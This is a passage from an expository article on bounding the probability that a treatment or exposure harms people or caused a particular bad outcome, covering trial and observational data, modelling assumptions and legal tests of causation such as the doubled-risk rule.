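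The same reasoning applies as for two treatments. The share of patients who fit the whole pattern cannot be larger than the smallest of these figures, 74.3%. At most 23% of patients miss the first part, 10% the second and 25.7% the third, so at most 58.7% miss at least one part and at least 41.3% fit all three. In this example, adding records of patients who chose their own treatment narrows the range to between 50.9% and 58.8%.

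Before this work, researchers could find the sharp range for such a pattern by linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value that a set of constraints allows. But the program has one unknown for each combination of response pattern and chosen treatment. With three treatments and three outcomes there are 81 unknowns, and with ten of each there are 100 billion. Shu and colleagues replaced the program with formulas that can be evaluated directly. They proved that the formulas always give valid limits, and checked by computer that the limits were sharp for three and four values. That the limits are sharp in general remained a conjecture.

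In October 2026, Shu and Li proved it for any number of treatments and outcomes in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*. They first showed that many of the program's unknowns are irrelevant to a given pattern, because it only matters which parts of the pattern a person fits, which treatment they took and what happened to them. For the maximum, they constructed a population that reaches it. For the minimum, they had to spread out the people who fit each part of the pattern so that as few as possible fit every part, which they treated as a problem of sending flow through a network with limited capacity. A classical theorem about such networks gives this minimum as the largest of 2^k expressions, where k is the number of treatments in the pattern, and Shu and Li showed that only k + 2 of them can matter. They also combined the formulas for different kinds of question into one.

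The result covers one response pattern at a time, but harm usually includes several. Suppose that under both an action and its default, a third of people have a bad outcome, a third a middling one and a third a good one. The action could harm someone by turning good into middling, good into bad, or middling into bad. Each of these patterns could apply to as much as a third of the population, so adding the maximums gives 100%. But the third who would have the bad outcome under the default cannot end up worse, so the true maximum is two thirds. The bounds that Mandel and Rodan use give the right answer for the total probability of harm.

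### Direct and indirect harm

Yan and colleagues divide harm into a direct part and an indirect part that works through an intermediate factor, called a mediator. Suppose a drug affects survival both directly and by lowering blood pressure. To separate the two routes, they introduce a third potential outcome, which is what would happen if a patient took the drug but kept the blood pressure they would have had without it. The drug does direct harm if this third outcome is worse than the outcome without the drug, and indirect harm if the outcome with the drug's full effect is worse than the third outcome. Total harm, as before, compares only the outcomes with and without the drug.

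The parts do not add up to the total. Yan and colleagues show this with a population made up of two equal groups, which would look like this for the blood pressure drug:

| | Without the drug | With the drug, blood pressure unchanged | With the drug, blood pressure lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | survive | die | survive |
| Second half | die | survive | die |

The drug's direct effect would kill the first half of the patients, but the fall in blood pressure saves them. The reverse is true for the second half. Direct harm and indirect harm are both 50%, yet total harm is zero because the drug changes nobody's outcome.

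The drug leaves nobody in this population worse off, so it harms no one under the counterfactual definition. The figures for the two routes are still useful to someone who might change one of them. For example, giving the first half of these patients a second drug to keep their blood pressure up would kill them.

These figures also rest on stronger assumptions. The trial randomizes the drug but not blood pressure, and no patient experiences the in-between outcome. Yan and colleagues therefore adjust for the recorded covariates and assume that no unrecorded factor influences both the mediator and the final outcome. This lets them estimate how often each in-between outcome would occur. They can still only bound the harm, because they do not know how the outcomes pair up within each person.

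They applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. The offer improved adults' mental health on average. With neighbourhood poverty as the mediator and a psychological distress score as the outcome, they estimated that the offer harmed between 34% and 48% of adults overall. The range was 32% to 46% for direct harm and 4% to 94% for indirect harm. The indirect range is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it about whether changing neighbourhoods was bad for people. Even a slight increase in distress counts as harm, so the figures do not mean that a third of adults became ill.

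### Sampling error and how to estimate the range

The ranges so far assume exact recovery rates, but real trials only estimate them. A larger trial reduces this sampling error but does not narrow the range itself. Suppose a trial of the running example has 100 patients in each group, and 80 recover with treatment and 50 without. The estimated range for harm is 0 to 20%, and the upper limit has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With 10,000 patients in each group and the same recovery rates, the margin falls to less than one point, but the estimated range is still 0 to 20%.

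Li, Mao and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Adequate Size of Experimental and Observational Samples*, calculated how many observations it takes to estimate such limits to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. It takes 385 for a limit that is a single recovery rate and 1,537 for one that is the difference between two rates, where the second figure comes from a cautious calculation that adds the two margins of error. For limits that combine a trial with observational data, they recommend as many as 6,147 observations of each kind. In their simulations, samples of 385 and even 1,537 sometimes gave an estimated minimum above the true value.

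Covariates make estimation harder, because dividing the patients into groups leaves fewer in each. The obvious method, putting each group's estimated recovery rates into the formulas, can find harm where there is none. For example, a treatment that affects nobody might be tested in 100 groups with 20 treated and 20 untreated patients each, half of whom recover. By chance, the treated patients will do worse in some groups and better in others. The formula for the minimum counts the apparent losses and replaces the apparent gains with zero, so the estimated minimum share of patients harmed is 6% on average.

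Kallus avoids this by using one set of patients to predict which groups the treatment makes worse off, and another to estimate how much it lowers recovery in those groups. The method splits the data into several portions, makes the prediction from all but one, and estimates the loss in the remaining portion. It repeats this until each portion has been held out once. In the example of the useless treatment, the groups that looked bad by chance would show no loss on average among the new patients, so the estimated minimum would be close to zero.

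Mistakes in the predictions also become less dangerous. The estimated loss gets smaller if the method wrongly includes a group that the treatment helps or misses a group that it makes worse off, so the reported minimum tends to be too low, never too high. By a similar argument, the reported maximum tends to be too high. Kallus proves that in a large randomized trial, where the investigators know each patient's chance of receiving the treatment, poor predictions can make the range wider than necessary but cannot make it wrong, apart from sampling error.

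Makarov bounds need even more care, because the investigator has to find the threshold with the largest gap, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large. Yan and colleagues compared the obvious method with a corrected one, similar to Kallus's, in simulated studies of 5,000 people. In one setting, the obvious method's intervals for total harm contained the true range in only 7% of simulations, even though they were supposed to allow for sampling error. The corrected method's intervals contained it in every simulation.

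The choice of method also mattered in the voucher experiment. Using the same data, the obvious method gave a minimum total harm of 13% and the corrected one gave 34%. Such a large gap in a figure meant to be a guaranteed minimum is a reason to treat the 34% with some caution.

Yan and colleagues allow for sampling error by subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the estimated minimum and adding 1.96 standard errors to the estimated maximum. The range for total harm from the vouchers then widens from 34–48% to 31–52%, and the range for indirect harm widens from 4–94% to 0–97%. Almost all of the uncertainty about indirect harm would therefore remain even if the experiment had enrolled millions of families.

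## What can narrow the range further, and what must be assumed?

Records of what people choose for themselves sometimes narrow the range for harm, but enrolling more patients does not. When such records don't exist or don't help, narrowing the range requires an assumption about how the two potential outcomes are related in the same person.

### What people's own choices reveal

The drug in the earlier example kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it and cures everyone else. In a trial, 80% recover with the drug and 50% without it, so the probability of harm could be anything from 0 to 20%. Suppose the allergic patients know about their allergy, so once the drug is on sale, they avoid it and everyone else takes it. Everyone who takes the drug recovers, as do half of those who avoid it, so 90% of patients recover overall.

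A harmless drug could not produce that figure, because avoiding it would never save anyone and the recovery rate could not exceed the 80% who recover when everyone takes it. At least 10% of patients must therefore have recovered only because they avoided the drug. The harm also cannot exceed 10%, because anyone the drug would harm either took it and died or avoided it and recovered. The records show that nobody took it and died, and that 10% avoided it and recovered. Together, the trial and the records fix the probability of harm at exactly 10%, which neither could do alone.

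The trial misses this information because it overrides people's choices. It gives the drug to allergic patients as often as to anyone else, which makes the average effect trustworthy but hides the link between what patients would have chosen and how they would have fared. Mueller and Pearl point out that confounding, normally the main weakness of observational data, is an advantage here. People choose based on symptoms, family history or hunches, any of which may indicate how the treatment would affect them. If patients chose at random, the records would add nothing to the trial.

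### The combined bounds

Tian and Pearl derived the sharp bounds for a trial combined with observational records. As before, let p0 be the recovery rate if nobody takes the treatment and p1 the rate if everybody does. Let r be the recovery rate when people choose for themselves, A = 1 mean that a person chose the treatment, and Y = 1 mean that they recovered. Then

- the minimum harm is the largest of 0, p0 − p1, r − p1 and p0 − r;
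- the maximum harm is the smallest of p0, 1 − p1, P(A = 1, Y = 0) + P(A = 0, Y = 1), and p0 − p1 + P(A = 1, Y = 1) + P(A = 0, Y = 0).

The terms 0, p0 − p1, p0 and 1 − p1 are the bounds from the trial alone, and the remaining terms use the records. In the minimum, r − p1 is how much the recovery rate would fall if everyone who avoids the treatment took it, and p0 − r is how much it would rise if everyone who takes the treatment stopped. If either difference is positive, the treatment harms at least that share of people. In the maximum, P(A = 1, Y = 0) + P(A = 0, Y = 1) is the share who took the treatment and died or avoided it and recovered, which includes everyone the treatment harms. The last term applies the same reasoning to the people the treatment helps, then subtracts the average benefit, p1 − p0, to convert a limit on the share helped into a limit on the share harmed.

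These formulas can be derived by treating a person's choice like any other covariate. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* calls this choice the "intention to treat". Most trials don't record it, but Sarvet and Stensrud explain how to work out the recovery rates for each choice anyway. The control group is a mixture of people who would have taken the treatment and people who would have avoided it. Records from outside the trial show how large each group is and how avoiders fare without treatment, so subtracting the avoiders' recoveries from the control group's total gives the takers' recovery rate without treatment. The same method gives the avoiders' recovery rate with treatment. Calculating the covariate bounds separately for takers and avoiders, then averaging, gives exactly Tian and Pearl's formulas.

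The minimum harm therefore exceeds zero only if the treatment lowers the recovery rate among takers or among avoiders. For a treatment that helps on average, this means that people who choose for themselves must recover more often than if everyone were treated (r > p1) or less often than if nobody were (r < p0).

Otherwise, the records can only lower the maximum, and often not by much. *Personalized and Situation-Specific Decision Making* (Mueller, 2025) gives an invented example in which 80% of patients would recover with surgery and 60% would recover without it, so harm lies between 0 and 20%. Doctors operate on 40% of patients, and half of these recover. Of the patients who don't have surgery, 70% recover. These records lower the maximum harm only from 20% to 18%, but they are more informative about who is at risk. They imply that every patient whose doctor decides against surgery would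 have recovered with it, so any harm must fall on the patients whose doctors operate.

### One average effect, two different answers

Records make a bigger difference in Mueller and Pearl's invented example of a drug that looks deadly for women in the observational data. In the trial, the drug raises survival by 28 percentage points, from 21% to 49%, for both women and men. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose to take it. Among women, 27% of those who take the drug survive, compared with 70% of those who don't. Among men, 70% survive whether or not they take it.

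| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survive if everyone takes the drug, p1 | 48.9% | 49% |
| Survive if nobody takes it, p0 | 21% | 21% |
| Survive when people choose, r | 39.9% | 70% |
| Harm, from the trial alone | 0–21% | 0–21% |
| Harm, from the trial and the records | 0% | 21% |
| Benefit, from the trial and the records | 27.9% | 49% |

For men, r exceeds p1 by 21 points, so the drug harms at least 21% of them. It cannot harm more, because only 21% would survive without it. For women, the drug can help only the 18.9% who took it and survived and the 9% who avoided it and died. Together they make up 27.9%, which exactly equals the average gain, so the drug harms no women. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, whereas a man faces a difficult decision.

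Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that the exact answer for men comes from determinism hidden in the numbers. Calculating how takers and avoiders would fare under each action reveals this determinism and gives a similar pattern for women.

| | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who take it | 70% | 0% |
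| Men who avoid it | 0% | 70% |
| Women who take it | 27% | 0% |
| Women who avoid it | 100% | 70% |

Every man who takes the drug would have died without it, and every man who avoids it would have died with it, so all of them somehow avoided the choice that meant certain death. Sarvet and Stensrud use a result from *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* to show that a trial and records together give a single figure for harm only if, under at least one of the actions, takers are all certain to survive or all certain to die. The same must be true of avoiders, and real diseases rarely meet these conditions.

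Mueller and Pearl say that they constructed the numbers to give clean answers and that data will not generally do so. A modest change would replace the exact answer with a range. If 60% of the male takers had survived instead of 70%, harm among men would lie between 14% and 21%.

The objection therefore challenges the exactness of the answer more than the method. Even with the changed figures, the records show that a drug with a large average benefit would kill at least one man in seven who would otherwise live. Sarvet and Stensrud agree that the original data reveal harm, and they specify that all of it falls on the men who avoid the drug. They add that an analyst could have found this by comparing average survival rates among avoiders, without any counterfactual definition of harm. This bears on the separate dispute over whether such harm should guide treatment.

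### When a trial and records do not match

Combining the two sources requires them to describe the same people. As Sarvet and Stensrud explain, a treatment must have the same average effect on similar patients whether they chose it or an investigator assigned it. Patients in the trial must also resemble those outside it, and nothing relevant may change between the study and the decisions it informs.

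Real trials may not fully meet these conditions. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that the fears and expectations created by taking part in a trial can affect how patients respond, and that investigators recruit patients by strict health criteria. For such reasons, investigators often trust only the difference between the two recovery rates, hoping the distortions in each will cancel out.

*Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data* (Mueller and Pearl, 2023) derives bounds for this situation. Applied to the earlier example, they still put harm among women at zero, but harm among men could be anything from 0 to 30%. The 21% figure therefore depends on trusting each of the trial's survival rates, not just the difference between them.

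Mueller's analysis of Project STAR shows how much can go wrong with real data. This experiment in Tennessee randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. In second grade, 79.1% of pupils in small classes had high maths scores, compared with 74.6% in regular classes. In comparison schools outside the experiment, 87.2% did. Mueller calculates that small classes benefited between 13% and 24% of pupils, far more than the average gain of 4.5 points suggests, and harmed between 8% and 19%. With the experimental data alone, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 21%.

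These figures are hard to believe. In the comparison schools, 78% of the pupils in small classes had high scores. If the two sets of schools had similar pupils, the subtraction described above implies that only 12% of those children would have had high scores in regular classes. A simpler explanation is that the comparison schools had stronger pupils, or differed in some other way. The data on their small classes were also thin. Mueller found only 15 pupils there in classes of 17 or fewer, and therefore raised the limit for a small class in those schools to 20.

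Investigators can avoid the problem by recording participants' preferences before randomizing them, although people may not always do what they say they would.

### Assuming that nobody ends up worse off

Many analysts eliminate the range by assuming monotonicity, which means that the action never changes anyone's outcome in one stated direction. If that direction is from recovery to death, the treatment harms nobody, and in the running example it helps exactly 30% of patients. Tian and Pearl use the assumption to calculate how many people an action affects, and it also yields an exact probability of necessity. But it can't be used to find out how many people the action harms, because it sets that number to zero from the start.

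A trial refutes the assumption if it shows that the treatment lowers the recovery rate. Adding records makes the test stricter, because r must then lie between p0 and p1. The data for men in Mueller and Pearl's example fail this test, since 70% of the men survive when they choose for themselves but only 49% would survive if all of them took the drug. The Project STAR data fail it too. Tian and Pearl note that a failure can also mean that the trial and the records come from different populations, which seems the more likely explanation for Project STAR.

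Passing the test proves very little. If patients in the running example chose whether to take the drug by tossing a coin, 65% would recover. That is between 50% and 80%, so the assumption would pass even if the drug killed every allergic patient.

Mueller finds that data would confirm that an action harms nobody only if an exact equality held, such as nobody recovering without the treatment or everybody recovering with it. The women in the drug example satisfy a less obvious equality, in which the average gain matches the largest possible benefit. No finite sample can establish that two rates are exactly equal, so in practice data can refute monotonicity but never confirm it. Mueller also describes a case where monotonicity is self-evident, in which nobody could buy a product without seeing its advertisement. The assumption is unnecessary there, because p0 is zero and the trial bounds already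 rule out harm.

A weaker version allows some harm but caps it. In another of Mueller's invented examples, a company learns that a drug's molecular mechanism could harm at most 24% of patients. Combined with trial data and records, this cap narrows the range for benefit from 33–53% to almost exactly 33%. For harm, however, it only replaces the calculated maximum with an assumed one, which is no more reliable than the biology behind it.

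### How the two outcomes go together

An analyst can also make an assumption about how strongly recovery without the treatment is associated with recovery with it, instead of ruling harm out. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* describes everything that a trial leaves open with one number, ξ (the Greek letter xi), which is the share of people whose outcome the treatment changes, for better or worse. In the running example, the share helped exceeds the share harmed by 30 percentage points, so the probability of harm is (ξ − 0.3)/2.

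| How the two outcomes go together | Share affected, ξ | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| As closely as the rates allow | 30% | 0% |
| Independently | 50% | 10% |
| As oppositely as the rates allow | 70% | 20% |

Under independence, the half of patients who would recover untreated are as likely as the rest to die if treated. We seldom have much reason to believe this. Patients who are young or otherwise healthy tend to do well with or without treatment, so the two outcomes are probably positively related. A safer assumption is non-negative dependence, meaning that patients who would recover untreated are at least as likely as others to recover if treated. At most 20% of them would then die from the treatment. This assumption halves the maximum share of all patients harmed, from 20% to 10%, and leaves the minimum at zero.

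Even this assumption can fail. A vigorous immune system might let patients survive the disease but also cause the allergic reaction to the drug. The drug would then be most likely to kill the patients who would have recovered without it. If every allergic patient would have recovered without the drug, the probability of harm would be the full 20%.

The limit on harm also depends on whether the assumption applies to the whole population or within groups of similar patients. In the earlier example with two equal groups, treatment lowers recovery from 90% to 70% in one group and raises it from 10% to 90% in the other. Assuming non-negative dependence in the whole population limits harm to at most 10%, but assuming it within each group limits harm only to at most 14%. The second limit is higher because the group with the higher recovery rate without treatment has the lower rate with treatment,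 which adds negative dependence across the whole population.

Other data can refute an assumption of this kind by showing more harm than it allows. For the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, non-negative dependence would limit harm to 0.21 × 0.51, or about 11%, but the combined data show that it is 21%. If the data show less harm than the limit, the assumption may still be false.

### Limiting the number who recover either way

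Most assumptions lower the maximum probability of harm, but Peña (2023), in *On the Probability of Immunity*, considers one that can raise the minimum. Peña calls people "immune" if they would recover with or without treatment. Everyone who would recover untreated is either immune or harmed by the treatment, so the probability of harm equals p0 minus the share who are immune. In the running example, if experts knew that at most 40% of patients were immune, the treatment would harm at least 10%.

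In Peña's example, a company wants to advertise that its drug benefits at least half of patients. The trial shows recovery rates of 76% with the drug and 31% without it. Together with records, this puts the share of patients who benefit between 45% and 61%, which doesn't support the claim because the minimum is below half. Then a publication reports that no more than 25% of the population is immune. This raises the minimum to 51%, so the company can go ahead with its campaign.

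But the same finding means that the drug harms at least 6% of patients, because 31% would recover without it and at most 25% are immune. Before the finding was published, the data were compatible with no harm. An assumption that strengthens the case for a drug's benefit can therefore also imply that the drug harms some patients.

Such a limit is hard to justify. Nobody can observe that a patient would recover both with and without treatment, so experts would need biological evidence, such as the frequency of a protective gene variant. The trial does rule out limits that are too low. In the running example, 80% of patients recover with treatment and 50% without it, so at least 30% must be immune.

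### Working without a trial

Sometimes there is no trial, only records of what people chose and what happened to them. The pairing of the two outcomes is still uncertain, and confounding makes p0 and p1 uncertain too. An analyst can account for confounding with sensitivity parameters, which are assumed limits on how strongly an unmeasured factor might matter.

In *Bounding the probabilities of benefit and harm through sensitivity parameters and proxies*, Peña (2023) bounds the probability of harm using the highest and lowest recovery rates that any level of an unmeasured factor could produce under each action. In Peña's hypothetical example, survival and treatment for a disease both depend on whether a patient belongs to a minority group, but the law forbids storing that information. From the records alone, the probability of harm could be anywhere from 0 to 22%. An epidemiologist with only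 a rough idea of the survival rates in the two groups could lower the maximum to 18%.

In the example, 8.4% of the population avoid treatment and survive, and 24% take it. Suppose the epidemiologist is confident that no more than 40% of either group would survive untreated. Then at most 9.6% of the population are takers who would have survived without treatment, so p0 is at most 18%, and harm, which cannot exceed p0, is at most 18% too.

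Even perfect knowledge of the missing factor would not give an exact answer. Peña constructed the example, so the true values of p0 and p1 are known, and they still allow harm of anywhere from 0 to 12%. Sensitivity parameters of this sort make up for the lack of a trial, but they give no information about the pairing, which a trial also leaves undetermined. To explore the pairing, an analyst would have to vary ξ as well.

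Peña's other method uses a proxy instead of guesswork. A proxy is a measured variable that reflects the unmeasured one, as a patient's neighbourhood might reflect group membership. The method yields narrower bounds from the records alone, but it requires the proxy to carry no information about treatment or survival beyond what group membership would provide. A neighbourhood with poor access to hospitals would violate this requirement, and researchers could not reliably detect the violation from the records, which do not include group membership.

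### Partial causal diagrams

A causal diagram uses arrows to show which variables affect which others. It can narrow the range for harm by ruling out some of the ways the treatment might work. Suppose a drug affects recovery only by lowering blood pressure, and that it brings everyone's to a healthy level. Without the drug, half of patients would have healthy blood pressure. Of patients with healthy blood pressure, 80% recover, compared with 20% of those with high blood pressure. The recovery rates are then the familiar 80% with the drug and 50% without it.

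The drug cannot harm the half whose blood pressure would have been healthy anyway, because it changes nothing for them. Of the other half, only 20% would recover without the drug, so the drug harms at most 10% of all patients, not 20%. Mueller's general formula for cases like this assumes that nothing else influences both blood pressure and recovery.

Earlier methods usually needed a complete causal diagram, which researchers seldom have. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) presents a method that uses whatever pieces they know. It extends the linear programs used for several treatments, adding covariates to the unknowns and turning each piece of causal knowledge into a further constraint. Researchers can therefore use a table of recovery rates by age and another by sex, even if nobody has published the rates by age and sex together.

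Xie and Li tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated populations for each diagram. Adding two covariates to the trial and records reduced the average width of the range from 27 percentage points to 19. Adding one confounder and one mediator reduced it from 28 points to 23. They report these widths for benefit, but the widths for harm are the same because the trial fixes the difference between benefit and harm.

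Most of the improvement came from information that older methods could already use. In the simulations with two covariates, using the better one alone reduced the width of the range to 18.8 points, and using both reduced it only to 18.6. Adding the mediator to the confounder reduced the width from 24.2 to 23.1 points.

Using mediators also requires stronger assumptions. Xie and Li assume, for example, that once we know a patient's covariates and their blood pressure with the drug, their blood pressure without it doesn't help predict whether they would recover with it. No experiment can check this directly, because we can't observe both blood pressures in the same patient at once. The range is also harder to compute. Xie and Li warn that a computer may find a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, which can make the reported range too narrow.

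### Exact answers from fitted models

A structural causal model fitted to data gives an exact probability of harm because its equations, like those of a computer simulation, specify every patient's outcome under both actions. But the data determine only the features of the equations that affect the recovery rates. The rest comes from the functional form, the kind of equation the analyst chose to fit.

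Tian and Pearl warn that probabilities of this sort are sensitive to the functional relationships between causes and effects, even without confounding. In the minority group example, Peña specifies every recovery rate, but the true probability of harm remains unknown because the rates do not determine how each patient's two outcomes are related.

A simple model might give each patient a health score, add a fixed amount for treatment, and predict recovery if the total exceeds a threshold. If treatment helps on average, the fixed amount is positive, so treatment never lowers anyone's score and the model's estimate of harm is zero whatever else the data show. Adding the same amount for every patient is a form of the monotonicity assumption that is easier to overlook.

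A more flexible model gives each patient two scores, one for each action, and lets the scores be correlated. If both scores follow bell-shaped distributions, fitting the model to the running example gives a probability of harm of about 4% when the correlation is 0.5, 10% when it is zero, and 16% when it is −0.5. All three versions fit the trial equally well. An analyst who picks one correlation will get a single figure, and a larger trial will shrink its margin of error, even though the trial contains no information about the correlation. Richens and colleagues' experiment with drug doses also relies on a fitted model, so its figures for harm depend on assumptions of this kind.

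It is more honest to report how the answer changes as the correlation varies, but doing so brings back most of the original range unless there is some outside reason to prefer certain correlations.

The following table compares the options, using the running example and its trial range of 0 to 20% where possible.

| Addition | Effect on the range for harm | Can data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Records of people's own choices | Can raise the minimum and lower the maximum; no effect if choices are unrelated to outcomes | Partly: some mismatches between trial and records show up, but others do not |
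| The action never makes anyone worse off | Sets harm to zero | Data can refute it, but can confirm it only through exact equalities |
| Independent outcomes | Gives a single figure, 10% | Data can refute it if they exclude that figure, but cannot normally confirm it |
| Non-negative dependence | Lowers the maximum from 20% to 10% | Data can refute it if they show more harm than it allows |
| A limit on how many recover either way | Can raise the minimum; a limit of 40% raises it to 10% | Data can reject a limit that is too low |
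| Sensitivity parameters for confounding | Narrow the range from records alone, but do not settle the pairing | Observed recovery rates exclude some values |
| A proxy for a confounder | Narrows the range from records alone | Mostly not, because the confounder is unmeasured |
| A partial causal diagram | Narrows the range by an amount that depends on the diagram; to 0–10% in the blood pressure example | Some parts, such as whether the drug works only through blood pressure |
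| A fitted structural model | Gives a single figure | Data can test its recovery rates, but not the pairing it implies |

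## How likely is it that an action caused one particular bad outcome?

To tell a family how likely it is that a drug caused their relative's death, we need the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the patient would have lived without the drug. Trial data often leave an even wider range of possible values for this probability than for the share of people harmed.

### From the share harmed to a single case

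Let q1 be the risk of the bad outcome with the action and q0 the risk without it. Everyone the action harms has the bad outcome when exposed to it. Among exposed people who have the bad outcome, the share harmed is therefore the probability of harm divided by q1. Dividing the trial's bounds on harm by q1 gives the bounds that Tian and Pearl derived for the probability of necessity without confounding:

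max(0, q1 − q0) / q1 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(q1, 1 − q0) / q1.

In the running example, q1 is 20% and the probability of harm is between 0% and 20%, so the probability of necessity can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. It is 0% for treatment 1, which harms nobody, 50% for treatment 2, and 100% if the treatment harms 20% of people, the most that the trial results allow. Even a perfect trial therefore can't narrow down the probability that the treatment caused a treated patient's death.

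The bounds are more informative when the action raises the risk. Suppose 3% of people exposed to a chemical fall ill, compared with 2% of people who are not exposed. The probability of necessity is then between (3 − 2) / 3, or one third, and 1. Of 10,000 exposed people, 300 fall ill, and 200 would have fallen ill without the chemical. At least 100 of the 300 would therefore have stayed healthy without it. But the chemical might have protected all 200 of those people and made 300 others ill, in which case it caused every illness among the exposed.

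The maximum probability that the exposure caused the illness is 1 whenever the risks with and without exposure add up to 100% or less, as they do for almost every disease. So without further assumptions, data on these risks can show that an exposure probably caused someone's illness, but not that it probably didn't.

### The rule of doubled risk

In civil cases, courts commonly ask whether the defendant's action more likely than not caused the injury. Many have required a relative risk (the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it) above 2. In Cook v. United States (1982), a federal court in California reasoned this way about a nerve disorder that some people developed after swine flu vaccination. *Causal attribution with confidence* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) describes a 2004 ruling on silicone breast implants that also required a doubled risk.

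The bounds support half of this rule. When exposure raises the risk, the minimum probability of necessity is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk. If RR is above 2, the minimum is above 50%, so exposure more likely than not caused the illness, as long as there is no confounding and the plaintiff resembles the people in the study. But a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that causation is improbable. The chemical in the example has a relative risk of 1.5, and the probability that it caused a given illness could be anything from one third to 1. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking, makes the same point and adds that courts must weigh the figure alongside any other evidence about the plaintiff.

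Zhang and colleagues invented an example in which relative risk is badly misleading. Half of the population has a characteristic, such as a gene variant, that reverses the effect of the exposure.

| | Ill if exposed | Ill if not exposed | Minimum probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the characteristic | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| People without it | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| Everyone, from the pooled risks | 25% | 45% | 0% |
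| Everyone, using the characteristic | 25% | 45% | 60% |

Exposure nearly halves the overall risk (the relative risk is 5/9), yet it caused at least 60% of the illnesses among exposed people. If the court knows that the plaintiff has the characteristic, the probability that exposure caused the plaintiff's illness is at least 75%.

### Exact answers and the correction for confounding

If exposure never protects anyone and there is no confounding, the probability of necessity is exactly (q1 − q0) / q1, which epidemiologists call the excess risk ratio. For the chemical, it is one third. The probability then exceeds one half if and only if the relative risk exceeds 2, so a court that rejects a claim because the relative risk is 1.5 is in effect assuming that the chemical never prevents the illness.

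Plaintiffs usually chose or stumbled into their exposure, however, and they may differ from people in a trial. For someone who chose a drug, a trial alone leaves the probability of necessity anywhere from 0 to 1, because it doesn't reveal how people who choose the drug would fare without it. Records of people's choices alone don't help either. With both, and still assuming that the drug never prevents the outcome, Tian and Pearl obtain an exact formula. If r1 and r0 are the observed risks among people who take the drug and people who avoid it, then

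probability of necessity = (r1 − r0) / r1 + (r0 − q0) / P(took the drug and had the bad outcome).

The first term is the excess risk ratio from the records, and the second corrects it for confounding. Tian and Pearl apply the formula to an invented lawsuit over the death of a Mr. A. In a trial, 1.6% of patients died with the drug and 1.4% without it, so the manufacturer can point to an excess risk ratio of only 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of patients take the drug, and 0.2% of them die, compared with 2.8% of those who avoid it. The first term is therefore (0.2 − 2.8) / 0.2, or −13, which is impossible for a probability. The correction is (2.8 − 1.4) / 0.1, or 14, where 0.1 is the percentage of all patients outside the trial who take the drug and die. The two terms add up to 1, so the probability that the drug caused Mr. A's death is 1.

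Avoiders who die make up 1.4% of all patients, which is also the share who would die if nobody took the drug. So every patient who would die without the drug must be an avoider, and everyone who took it and died would otherwise have lived. This holds without assuming that the drug never saves anyone.

Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and the conclusion is very sensitive to them. If the trial's death rate without the drug were 1.5% instead of 1.4%, the formula would give 0 instead of 1. At 1.5%, without the assumption that the drug never saves anyone, the answer could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The formula divides by the share of patients who take the drug and die, which is only 0.1%, so a tiny error in the trial can move the answer from one extreme to the other.

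### Illnesses that come early

Relative risk can also understate causation even if exposure never protects anyone. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, distinguish "excess" cases, which would not have occurred during the study period without the exposure, from "etiologic" cases, in which the exposure helped to cause the disease. Every excess case is etiologic, but the reverse is not true, because an exposure may bring forward an illness that the person would have had anyway.

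In their example, a group of soldiers is exposed to radiation in a nuclear test, and 24 of them develop leukaemia within 20 years. Six of these cases occur in the last five years. A perfect comparison group shows that 18 soldiers would have developed leukaemia within the same 20 years without the radiation.

The radiation may have caused mutations in six of the 24 soldiers with leukaemia and done nothing to the other 18. Or it may have aged everyone's bone marrow by five years, so that each case came five years early. Without the radiation, the six most recent cases would then have occurred after the 20-year period, and the other 18 would have occurred later within it. Both explanations give six excess cases, but radiation contributed to 25% of the illnesses under the first and to all of them under the second. The number of cases in each group cannot distinguish the two explanations, so choosing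 between them takes biological knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia.

The relative risk here is 24/18, or about 1.3, so a court that required a doubled risk would reject all 24 claims, even if radiation had made all of the illnesses occur earlier. The law doesn't obviously support that result. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts treat an exposure as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have happened later or not at all.

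Using rates of death over time does not solve the problem. Greenland and Robins imagine an exposure that halves everyone's remaining lifetime, and so contributes to every death. If the death rate is constant over time, the exposed die at exactly twice the rate of the unexposed, and the formula gives 50%. If investigators instead count deaths up to the average unexposed lifetime, the formula gives 27%. In 1989 they extended the argument to models in which exposure changes only a person's chance of falling ill.

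Greenland and Robins acknowledge that counting every illness that comes early treats someone who lost a day of healthy life the same as someone who lost 30 years. A court setting compensation would want to know how much healthy life the exposure took away, and that depends on the same unknown biology.

### How the law divides the uncertainty

All-or-nothing liability gives a plaintiff full compensation if causation is more likely than not, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the chemical's manufacturer exposed 10,000 people and 300 fell ill. The manufacturer would pay nothing under the doubled-risk test, although it caused at least 100 of the illnesses. If the risk with exposure were 5% instead of 3%, the manufacturer would have to compensate all 500 people who fell ill, although it might have caused only 300 of the illnesses.

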